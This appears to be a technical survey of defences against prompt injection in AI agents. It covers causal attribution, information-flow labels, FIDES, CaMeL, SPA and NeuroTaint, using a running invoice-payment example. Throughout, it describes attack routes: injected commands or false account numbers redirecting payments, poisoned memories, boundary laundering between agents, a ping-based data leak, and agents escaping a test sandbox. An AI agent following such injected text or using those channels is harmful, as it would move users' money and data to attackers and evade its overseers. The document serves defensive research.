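This table uses invented probabilities to show how leave-one-out attribution would score a transfer of 240 euros in four situations. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out the division by length, which affects both scores equally.

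| Situation | P with everything | P without the request | P without the invoice | Δ(request) | Δ(invoice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a), honest invoice, pay B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 0.06 |
| (b), honest invoice, pay B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 2.08 | 8.99 |
| (b), false billing details, pay C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 2.08 | 8.99 |
| (b), injected command, pay C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 8.70 |

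For the honest payment under (b), the invoice's score is log(0.80 / 0.0001) = 8.99 and the request's is log(0.80 / 0.10) = 2.08, so CausalArmor flags the invoice. This is expected, because without reading the invoice the agent could only guess how to pay the plumber correctly.

The second and third rows are identical because the agent does the same thing in both: it reads a payee from an invoice and pays it. An injected command looks different, but mainly in the request's column, where the score drops almost to zero. A rule that required some minimum contribution from the request would therefore catch the command and pass the honest payment. It would also pass the false billing details. (Kim and colleagues decline to treat a low score for the request as a sign of attack on its own, since a confused agent can lose track of the request without any attacker.)

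With cleaning, the false alarm in the second row should only briefly delay the payment to B, because the cleaner should keep the account number. The cleaner would probably keep the account number in the third row too, and the agent would then pay C.

### The same action from a different source

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem directly with 24 cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a Slack workspace and adding someone to a calendar event. In each case the user authorises an action that needs some value, such as Alice's account number. The user supplies the value in one version, and a legitimate tool returns it in another. The action, its effect and the user's permission are the same in both. A matched unauthorised version sends the money to Mallory.

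Researchers who could not get CausalArmor's code reconstructed its score from the published description and computed it with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The score is the contribution of the user's request minus that of the untrusted text, so a lower score looks more like an attack. When a harmless tool lookup supplied the value instead of the user, the score fell in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. When the action was also unauthorised, the score fell by a further 0.53 and 0.46 on average. The lookup therefore had a larger average effect than the loss of permission with both models, but it had the larger effect in 23 of 24 individual cases with Llama and only 14 of 24 with Gemma.

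No threshold separated the two kinds of action well.

| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, τ = 0 | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama, no false alarms | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma, τ = 0 | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma, no false alarms | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Because these cases were constructed, the rates don't measure how often a deployed system would raise false alarms. But the situation also occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. Among 29 privileged decisions from harmless runs, the user's request had the larger influence in 75% of those where the user supplied the needed value, but in 17% of those where the agent had to look it up.

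Over 240 trials of each kind, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Its judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. However, 138 unauthorised calls never reached the judge, compared with 70 authorised ones, because the second run had produced exactly the same call.

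Blocking a call doesn't determine how a run ends, and AttriGuard did better in complete runs. On 14 tasks with a conflicting instruction in the external text, it reduced the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 runs to 2. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that the user would also lose more authorised outcomes under this condition, but these rose from 38 to 47, which may be due to chance. When AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised proposal, the agent usually went back and did what the user wanted (12 of 13 times). When it blocked an authorised one, the agent never recovered (0 of 9). The team also found a flaw in the version they tested, where a block could cause the next batch of calls to skip the check, which affected 18 of 168 privileged calls.

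### What influence says about permission

Even a perfect causal test would not fully settle whether the user authorised a call. If removing all the untrusted text doesn't change the call, that text didn't hijack the agent at this step. That result would clear most payments under wording (a), but it doesn't show that the user authorised the call, because an agent can misread a request or mistype an account number without an attacker's help. If removing the user's request doesn't change the call, there is good reason to stop and ask, but MELON's false alarm on the unpaid bill shows that a document can prompt the same action the user wanted.

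When both the request and the document are necessary for the payment, as under (b), honest and dishonest payments have the same kind of cause. They differ in whether the invoice is genuine, and rerunning the agent cannot reveal this. Whether the agent may take the payee from an invoice at all depends on what the user or the operator has allowed.

Ahad and colleagues recommend treating influence as evidence and checking authority separately, so that an influence score alone never decides whether an action is allowed. They don't build such a system, but *APEX* (2026) describes one. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX turns the user's task into a contract that lists the permitted effects and where each argument may come from. It also replaces selected pieces of untrusted content with unique tokens, placed so that no permitted route leads from them to an action. If a token appears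 in a proposed call, untrusted content has influenced the call, and this counts against the call only because the contract forbids it.

*APEX* reports attack success of 0% on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth. Its scope excludes harmful actions that the contract permits, such as a reply based on an email thread when the attacker controls only what the reply says. If the contract for "Pay the plumber's invoice" takes the payee from the invoice, a payment to account C is also out of scope.

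## Labelling data and checking labels before each tool call

Rerunning an agent gives an estimate of how much some untrusted text influenced a tool call. Information-flow control instead makes the pessimistic assumption that any text the model read before proposing the call may have influenced it. Every piece of data carries a label that records how far to trust the data and who may read it. Ordinary software combines the labels as the agent works and checks the result against a fixed rule before each tool call. No language model takes part in that check, so rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker get past it. But because the assumption is pessimistic, the check can block a payment that the attacker never influenced.

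### Labels, their order and the join

The mathematics dates from the 1970s, when the main worry was leaks from military and government computers. Access controls of the time determined who could open a file, but did not track what people copied out of it. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave every file, variable and user a security class, which agent researchers now call a label. In the model, a relation states which classes may flow into which, and an operation gives the class of anything computed from several inputs.

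In current notation, A ⊑ B means that data with label A may flow to a place with label B. Labels higher in this order are more restrictive. Data derived from inputs labelled A and B gets the join A ⊔ B as its label. The join is the least upper bound of A and B, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

Denning derived these properties by requiring the rules to be consistent. If data may move from A to B and from B to C, a rule against moving it directly from A to C is pointless, since a program could move it through B. Similarly, a rule that forbids copying a secret number but allows adding it to another number doesn't work, since adding zero produces a copy. A finite set of labels with a lowest member and a join of this kind forms a lattice.

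Two labels are enough for trust, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The order is T ⊑ U, because trusted data may go anywhere that untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The joins are T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. A summary of ten of the user's notes and one email from a stranger is therefore untrusted.

For confidentiality, the label can be the set of people who may read the data. Suppose the user and the plumber may read an invoice, while the user and a partner may read the household budget. Only people who may read both documents may read a note based on both, so the join is an intersection:

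{user, plumber} ⊔ {user, partner} = {user, plumber} ∩ {user, partner} = {user}.

A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, so S ⊑ R holds when everyone in R is also in S. A full label pairs the two parts, as in (U, {user, plumber}), and the software joins each part separately.

Denning's examples are about secrecy, but Biba's 1977 integrity model uses a similar structure to protect data from improper changes. Narisetty and colleagues map its two rules onto agents. A program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and a program may not modify anything above its level. So an agent that has read a stranger's email becomes untrusted, and an untrusted agent may not make a payment. A stricter version of Biba's model forbids the program to read lower-integrity data at all, so its level never drops. Some agent defenses follow the first version and let the agent read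 untrusted text, then restrict what it can do. Others follow the stricter version and keep that text away from the model that makes the decisions.

### The labelled agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES. It builds on a basic labelled version of the agent loop, which works as follows:

1. The operator's instructions and the user's request enter the context, normally with the lowest label, (T, everyone).
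2. The model reads the context and responds. Its response takes the join of the labels of everything in the context, because there is no reliable way to tell which parts the model used.
3. If the response is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument inherit that label. A policy check compares these labels with the rules for the tool, and the tool runs only if the call passes.
4. The tool returns a result. The result's label is the join of the label of the call, the labels of its arguments and the labels of all the data the tool read. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label.
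5. The result enters the context, and the loop goes back to step 2. The label of the context can become more restrictive in this way, but never less.

The rule about storage in step 4 prevents an easy way of bypassing the check. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to append a text from an external database to internal clinical notes and send the combined file to a doctor. The external text contains an injection. The agent can merge the files without reading them, so the injection has no effect until the agent opens the combined file. If that file had kept the trusted label of the clinical notes, the injection would enter the context as trusted text. Under step 4, the combined file is labelled untrusted because one of its sources was untrusted.

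In security terms, tools that bring in untrusted or secret data are sources, and calls whose effects matter are sinks. Costa and colleagues wrap each tool in a function that labels its results. One label can cover a whole result, or each field can have its own, so that the body of an email is untrusted while a timestamp added by the mail server is trusted. The basic loop loses this precision because a single untrusted field makes the entire context untrusted. The full version of FIDES avoids some of this loss by hiding such fields from the model in variables.

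### The two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the check in step 3. Under the policy for consequential actions, a call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. If the choice of tool has the label ℓ₀ and the arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, then the integrity part of

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

must be T. Someone has to decide which tools count as consequential. Transfers and deletions obviously do, and opening a file usually doesn't.

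The confidentiality policy applies to calls that send information out. Everyone who will see an argument, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat, must be one of its permitted readers. Some tools that appear only to fetch information also send it, because a website's operator can see what an agent requests.

With the confidentiality policy alone, an attacker could still hijack the agent to delete a file or send the plumber a message that the plumber is allowed to read, but could not get the user's bank statement sent to a stranger. The policy for consequential actions also stops the hijacked deletion. On its own, however, it would let the agent send secret data to an outsider as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest assuming that such a release is intentional. That assumption seems reasonable for attacks but less so for accidents,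 since a model can misread a request with no attacker involved.

The formal confidentiality guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent passes along directly, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes.

Microsoft announced in May 2026 that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Every piece of content carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label, and the framework checks these labels before a sensitive tool runs. Microsoft's documentation describes the feature as experimental.

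### The plumber's invoice, label by label

Suppose the invoice arrived by email. When Costa and colleagues had to infer who may read an email, they used the addresses of its sender and recipients, which here gives the user and the plumber. Suppose also that a transfer counts as consequential and opening a file doesn't. For wording (b), "Pay the plumber's invoice", the basic loop runs like this:

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context afterwards |
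|---|---|---|
| The user sends the request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| The agent proposes to open the invoice, and the check passes | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| The tool returns the invoice | (U, {user, plumber}) | (U, {user, plumber}) |
| The agent proposes a transfer to the account in the invoice | (U, {user, plumber}) | The check fails, so no money moves |

The last row is the same whether the account is B or C. It is also the same whether the attacker wrote a command or false billing details, which is an improvement on defenses that look for commands, but the honest plumber doesn't get paid either. Costa and colleagues found the same pattern in AgentDojo, where many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow what it says. They count these failures as intended behaviour, which is fair given the policy, though the user's bill would still be unpaid.

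For wording (a), where the user names both the amount and account B, the outcome depends on whether the agent pays before or after opening the invoice. If it pays first, the context contains only trusted text, so the transfer to B has the label T and goes through. If it first opens the invoice to copy a reference number, the context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the same transfer, although the user supplied every detail except the reference.

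This is the easiest of the three payments, but the basic loop can do worse on it than the methods described so far. A judge that compares the call with the request would find a match, and a causal test would probably show that the invoice made little difference. The loop keeps one label for the whole context, so it treats the invoice as a possible influence on everything the agent does after opening it. But an attacker can't weaken that label by spreading an injection over several documents or making it look relevant to the task, both of which can get past a causal test.

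In principle, the confidentiality policy could distinguish B from C. Only the user and the plumber may read the invoice, so its reference number may go to the plumber's account but not to anyone else's. To apply this rule, however, the software would need to know who owns account C, and if it knew that, it could already settle whether the payment is honest. The policy suits email better, because an address usually identifies a message's reader better than an account number identifies a payment's recipient.

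### Planning without reading untrusted text

In another design, suggested by the stricter version of Biba's rules, the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text and so keeps its trusted label. Willison (2023) proposed such a design with two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The two are connected by a controller, ordinary software that stores untrusted content in variables and passes it around without showing it to the privileged model.

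Willison's example is a request to summarise the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model, which sees only the name $VAR1, asks for a summary of it.
3. The controller gives the actual email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the text to the user.

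An injection in the email can take over the quarantined model, and Willison assumes that one eventually will. But that model can only produce text, which goes into a variable. The privileged model must not see the email or the summary, since the summary can contain a copy of the injection. Willison allows an exception for answers that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

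Willison called his own idea "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also leaves users open to attack, because the summary they see is still untrusted text and could contain a request to paste private data into a website. FIDES has a similar limit, since Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and check only tool calls.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues built a system that added labels to this kind of separation. Its planner receives the request, the steps so far and their results, except that a security monitor withholds any result that untrusted data has influenced. The planner can therefore revise its plan in response to a trusted calendar but not a stranger's email. A rule-based executor carries out the steps and may handle any data, using a separate model for tasks such as summarising. Wu and colleagues proved that, in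 their formal model, an attacker can't influence the sequence of steps. Costa and colleagues later objected that the working system did not fully match the model, because untrusted data could still affect plans through implicit flows, where data influences a choice without being copied.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the privileged model write its plan as a program before any untrusted data arrives. The program is in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*), and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter tracks which other variables each variable came from and tags each one with capabilities, which record the source of the data and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy.

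For wording (b), the program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("plumber_invoice")
payee   = quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)
transfer(payee, amount)
```

The attacker can write anything in the invoice but can't add a line to the program. An injected instruction to email the user's bank statements has no effect, because the program contains no call that sends email.

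*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity and defines it as execution that stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. A plan can include branches. For example, if the program pays invoices under 300 euros and asks the user about larger ones, the amount on the invoice determines which branch runs. Untrusted data can select among the plan's existing paths but can't create a new one.

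The separation also has a privacy benefit largely unrelated to injections. The planning model needs to be capable, but it receives only the user's request. The quarantined model has the simpler job of extracting data, so it could be a smaller model running on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planning model would then never see the user's email.

### Why a fixed plan doesn't protect the values

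In the program above, the attacker can't change which tools run, but the account number still comes from the invoice. If the invoice names C, or contains text that makes the quarantined model return C, then `payee` is C and the next line transfers the money to C.

The DeepMind team used a similar case, recounted in Willison's 2025 post, to show what the dual-model pattern was missing. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The agent correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, and send it. But if an attacker edits the address in the notes, the same steps send the document to the wrong person.

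CaMeL tags individual values to catch this. The interpreter has recorded that `payee` came from `invoice`, which is untrusted. If a policy requires a trusted payee for `transfer`, CaMeL stops the call and asks the user for approval. Without such a policy the transfer goes through, so the protection for values depends on the rules somebody has written for each argument.

This table compares the labels in the two designs, assuming that the agent opens the invoice before it pays:

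| Proposed payment | Basic labelled loop: choice of tool | Basic labelled loop: payee | Fixed plan: choice of tool | Fixed plan: payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a), to B | U | U | T | T |
| (a), to C | U | U | Not in the plan | Not in the plan |
| (b), to B | U | U | T | U |
| (b), to C | U | U | T | U |

The fixed plan solves the problem with wording (a). Account B is part of the program because the user typed it, and opening the invoice doesn't change the account's label. The reference number is untrusted, but a policy can allow untrusted data in a transfer's description while requiring a trusted payee. In the full version of FIDES, Costa and colleagues suggest the same division for messages, so that the recipient must be trusted but the text may come from a web search.

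For wording (b), the fixed plan lets the label of the call reflect the user's request for a payment, so only the origin of the payee remains in question. But B and C came from the same file and have the same label, so a policy that looks only at the label must allow both or stop both.

A policy can use other trusted information. In Willison's account, if the recipient is already on a list that the user trusts, CaMeL can send the email without asking. A list of saved payees could serve the same purpose for payments but, like a company's supplier register, it wouldn't cover a first payment to a new plumber. The system would have to ask the user to approve that payment, and Willison worries that people who see many such requests will start approving them automatically.

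### What the guarantee rests on

The checks described here are deterministic, so the same labels and policy always give the same answer. This is an advantage over using a model as judge, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as untrusted and places the labels, the software that propagates them and the software that enforces the policy in the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for any guarantee to hold. Narisetty and colleagues argue that real deployments will fail at the initial labelling, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this step well enough.

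FIDES's evaluation depended heavily on how the data was labelled. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injection tasks targeted it. This was a reasonable way to get a clear baseline, but it gave the defense perfect information about where the attacks would be, which someone labelling a real mailbox wouldn't have.

Email authentication can help, because mail servers can verify that a message came from the domain it names. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication establishes where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct. For example, the agent's software might label authenticated email from known contacts as trusted. If an attacker then takes over the plumber's mailbox and sends an invoice naming C, the message passes authentication and is labelled T, so both designs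 would pay C under wording (b).

According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A developer who forgets to label a tool's output could therefore give an attacker a way in. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block useful actions until somebody noticed the missing label.

Labels can also get lost when data moves between systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A label that stayed with the memory would have marked it as untrusted in each of those conversations.

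Peters-Gill and colleagues produced a similar failure between agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had a quarantined model summarise it, and passed the summary to a notification agent with a request to send it to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injection, which did not change the coordinating agent's plan or the database agent's plan. But the notification agent received the request and the summary as a single instruction, and treated all of it as coming from its user. Its planning model read the injection and added a step to email an outside address.

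They call this boundary laundering, and they fix it by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their extended version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Protecting each agent individually therefore stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, even though CaMeL's guarantee did not cover the whole system.

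Even correct labels protect only the calls that the software checks. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every request passes through the check. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. `ping` looks up the computer's name by sending a query across the internet, so an injection could leak a secret by hiding it in that name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The test environment restricted the agents' direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests for them.

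Hostile text that the user pastes in also defeats the fixed-plan designs, because the planning model reads it before writing the program. Costa and colleagues allow a different label for user messages where appropriate, so an interface that can distinguish typing from pasting could mark pasted text as untrusted. But it would then also block a user who had carefully copied account B from the plumber's real website.

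Finally, a trusted label means only that, if the labels are right, no untrusted data could have influenced the action. If the model enters account B by mistake on its own, neither labels nor a causal test can detect the error, but comparing the action with the user's request can.

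## Influence that leaves no copied data: implicit flows

A program can reveal a secret without copying any part of it. Suppose the plumber asks whether the user can pay this week, and a small program answers:

```
if balance > 1000 then reply = "yes" else reply = "no"
send(plumber, reply)
```

The plumber learns whether the balance is above 1,000 euros without receiving any of its digits. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, call this an implicit flow, meaning that the information travels through the program's control structure (its branches and loops). An explicit flow passes the data itself, as in `send(plumber, balance)`.

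Software that labels values while a program runs can easily miss an implicit flow. Suppose a program sets its reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a secret balance is above 1,000. The software can mark the reply as secret when it changes. But if the balance is 500, the reply never changes, and the "no" goes out with a public label. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that to catch this, the software would have to examine the branch the program didn't take.

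An agent's branches are hidden inside the model, but they have the same effect. Suppose a user asks an agent to release a pending payment to a plumber if everything is in order. A stranger's email claims that the plumber never finished the job, so the agent calls the tool that cancels the payment instead of the one that releases it. The call's only argument is a reference number from the bank, so searching it for text from the email would find nothing.

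The cancelled payment is an integrity problem because untrusted text steered the choice of tool, while the reply about the balance is a confidentiality problem because an observer learned a secret from the agent's behaviour. An attacker must write something the agent reads to steer a choice, and must see some effect of the agent's calls to learn a secret. An attacker who can do both could plant an injection that makes the agent's choices depend on a secret. Each visible yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, but fourteen are enough for a four-digit PIN.

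### Non-interference and explicit secrecy

The classical property that rules out both kinds of flow is non-interference. For confidentiality, it requires that changing the secrets never changes anything the attacker can see. Write d₁ =L d₂ when two versions of the stored data differ only in their secrets (L stands for "low", or public). A program satisfies non-interference if

d₁ =L d₂ implies output(d₁) = output(d₂),

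where "output" is everything the attacker can observe. The program that answers the plumber fails, because balances of 500 and 2,000 produce different replies.

Costa and colleagues prove a different property for FIDES, called explicit secrecy. It considers one run at a time. Let g be the combined effect of that run's tool calls on the stored data. If a run that starts from d₁ has the effect g, then for every d₂ with d₁ =L d₂,

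g(d₁) =L g(d₂).

One test reruns the agent's actual steps on data with different secrets and checks that the public part of the result stays the same. Because the steps are fixed, the test can't detect a secret that influenced which steps the agent chose.

In the program for the plumber, a run with a balance of 2,000 consists of setting the reply to "yes" and sending it. Replaying those two steps with a balance of 500 also sends "yes", so the program satisfies explicit secrecy even though it leaks.

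Explicit secrecy is usually more permissive than non-interference. However, *Explicit Secrecy*, the paper by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues that introduced the term, shows that each property accepts some programs that the other rejects. For example, a program that sends the balance if it is zero, and otherwise sends the number zero, satisfies non-interference because it always sends zero and reveals nothing. Yet it fails explicit secrecy, because replaying the step "send the balance" with a balance of 500 sends 500.

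The result also depends on what counts as data and what counts as control. Costa and colleagues treat what the tools store as data, and the planner's state and latest message as control, so their formal condition concerns what tool calls do to the store. The label check in FIDES also restricts secrets that the model has read and then written into a new call.

Costa and colleagues argue that proving non-interference would essentially require forbidding any call with publicly visible effects after any call that might read a secret. After checking the user's balance, an agent could not send the plumber any message for the rest of the run, even one about parking.

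Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, objects that non-interference would reject some agents for doing their job, such as a calendar assistant that has to reveal when the user is free to answer meeting requests. Dongol proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. An agent is "relatively secure" if an injection lets the attacker learn only what they could also have learned from the reference agent. Under this definition, an injection may make the assistant send the user's calendar, because an honest meeting request would have produced the same disclosure, but the agent fails if the injection makes it add a password reset code.

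### What a label on the whole context covers

The basic labelled loop can't detect whether text has steered the model, but it can still block the resulting call. Once the agent has read the email about the unfinished job, the loop treats the whole context, and every later choice of tool, as untrusted. If cancelling a payment counts as consequential, the check blocks that call even though it contains no text from the email.

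The measurements fit this. With GPT-4o and no policy check, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the basic loop on AgentDojo. With the check, they counted none. (Both counts exclude cases that they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly.)

Dongol proves a formal version, checked in the Isabelle proof assistant. If the controlling software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, no injection can leak more than the plan already reveals. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol equates the withdrawal rule with the FIDES policy for consequential actions when one label covers the whole context. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*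 (2026) extends the theorem from leaks to integrity.

The loop also blocks choices that no attacker influenced. On tasks without an attack, the check lowered the basic loop's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% in the banking suite and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. The rate fell little on travel tasks, because the policy allows many of their tools to run in an untrusted context. Dongol's definition doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the same tools, and even a monitor that denied every call would count as perfectly secure under it.

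Confidentiality is harder to cover. In the basic loop, a message that the agent writes after seeing the balance inherits the balance's label, so the check blocks it from going to the plumber. But the policy examines what a call sends, and making the call can itself reveal information. For example, if the plumber can see when someone opens a shared document, the agent opening it could reveal something about the balance. The full version of FIDES has a wider gap, because stored values keep their own labels. An agent could look at the balance and then forward one of two stored texts that the plumber is allowed to read. A policy that checks only the message's label would allow either text, and the agent's choice would reveal information about the balance.

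Refusing a call can also leak information. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent is allowed to fetch only a particular newsletter. An attacker injects an instruction to fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. The monitor permits the first call and denies the second, so an attacker who can see whether a call went out learns whether the secret is 0.

### Labelling the branches of a plan

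When the agent writes its plan as a program in advance, the branches become visible again, but labels attached only to values can miss what the branches reveal. CaMeL's developers report side channels in their own system, and Narisetty and colleagues identify these with the implicit-flow problem.

Dongol's "Tagged Branch" example shows how an implicit flow can leak private data. A plan queries the quarantined model, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. An injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes a check on the data it contains, and the attacker learns something about the notes. The example models CaMeL's normal mode. In strict mode, a value's tags also reflect the branch conditions it depended on. This is meant to stop such leaks, but Dongol leaves verification of strict mode to future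 work.

The older remedy is a program-counter label, which records how sensitive or untrusted the decisions leading to the current step were. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply it to agents. Their planner writes a complete plan in a small language before any tool runs. A verifier then goes through the plan, carrying a program-counter label pc. When it reaches a branch with condition p, it checks both sides using

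pc′ = pc ⊔ label(p),

and the label of each step is the join of the current program-counter label and the labels of the step's inputs. The verifier examines both branches before execution, so it also catches the case that defeated run-time labelling, where the program leaks by doing nothing.

In the plumber example, a plan might pay 240 euros to account B only if the invoice total is below 300. The user supplied the amount and the account, but whether the payment happens depends on the invoice. The transfer therefore inherits the invoice's untrusted label. If transfers require trusted inputs, SPA correctly applies the rule by rejecting the plan, even though the instruction is sensible.

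On AgentDojo, SPA reduced the success rate of a fixed attack to 0.0%. Turning on the flow checks also reduced utility from 53.0% to 29.0% when there was no attack. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to legitimate plans that pass untrusted tool output to actions requiring trusted input. The planner gets only one attempt, because feedback about rejected plans could let it keep revising an unsafe plan until the verifier accepted it.

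### Influence that waits in memory

Saved memory can delay the effect of untrusted text. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An injected command in the invoice could steer Tuesday's planning. If the invoice instead contained a false account number, the plan could follow the user's request exactly and still pay the attacker.

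SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its security label and a description for the planner. The description gives the result's format, what it represents and which request produced it. So on Tuesday, the planner can find the invoice without reading it. The value returns, with its original label, only when the plan runs.

To test this, Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ, a version of AgentDojo in which later requests depend on results from earlier ones. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with the flow checks on. When an earlier result was available and needed, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the checks. But retrieving a result is only part of the task, and the checks reduced overall utility without an attack from 62.5% to 35.3%. Tuesday's request is the same as wording (b), except that a night passes in between, so a policy that requires a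 trusted payee would still reject the payment, whether the invoice names B or C.

### Reconstructing influence after the run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which tries to establish whether an untrusted source influenced a tool call. NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph from the log of a finished run. Each node is a tool call, and each edge records how data or influence passed from one call to another. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels alongside the stored text. It restores them when the agent retrieves the text, even in another session days later.

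For each sink call, NeuroTaint then looks for content from the sources that could have reached it, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it attached to the source's text when the agent first read it. This part has to happen during the run, and it isn't possible for every source.
2. It measures how much of the wording the source and the call's arguments share, which can catch a partial quotation.
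3. It compares their meanings using embeddings, which can catch a paraphrase or translation.
4. It repeats the comparison with small chunks of the source, in case one relevant sentence sits in a long page.

If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint looks for control influence. It replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder, such as a statement that the search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

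NeuroTaint's test resembles the run-time causal tests, but the published prompt has a judge predict what the agent would do, and the confidence score is the judge's own estimate. The judge also receives the original history, including any injected text, so an attacker might be able to mislead it. Because NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time, duplicated content can hide an influence, as in other leave-one-out tests.

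Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios are designed so that untrusted content reaches or influences a sink. The rest are designed to have no such flow, although they may contain both a source and a sink. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged scenarios that contain a real flow) and recall (the share of real flows that the detector flags).

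| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Implicit control flows found | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Flows across sessions or agents found | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The baseline's scores say little about FIDES as Costa and colleagues published it. Cai and colleagues describe a baseline that looks for known paths from source tools to sink tools, and they conclude that FIDES misses implicit influence. In their main example, a poisoned search result makes an agent upload its findings to an outside server instead of running code. But published FIDES labels the model's response by its whole context, so in the basic loop the policy for consequential actions would block the upload. (The example isn't a pure implicit flow either, because the call copies the server's address from the search result.)

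As published, FIDES also labels what tools write to storage, so in principle it covers memory too, provided the labels survive between sessions, which they might not in a real deployment.

The baseline does not represent information-flow control well. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667, well above the baseline's 0.522. Whole-context labelling would behave much like that detector whenever an agent read something untrusted before calling a sink. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This looks more like a problem with how it was connected to those frameworks than a limit of information-flow control.

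NeuroTaint raised only one false alarm in 140 scenarios where a source and a sink both appeared without any flow between them. Whole-context labelling can't distinguish such scenarios from those with a real flow. However, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output merely covered the same topic as an untrusted source. Such overlap is probably common in real research tasks. If half of the 200 harmless scenarios had this overlap and NeuroTaint still flagged them all, its precision would fall to about 0.65.

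A second model can remove many of these false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint flagged to decide which a security filter should block, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and 8 of the 187 real flows.

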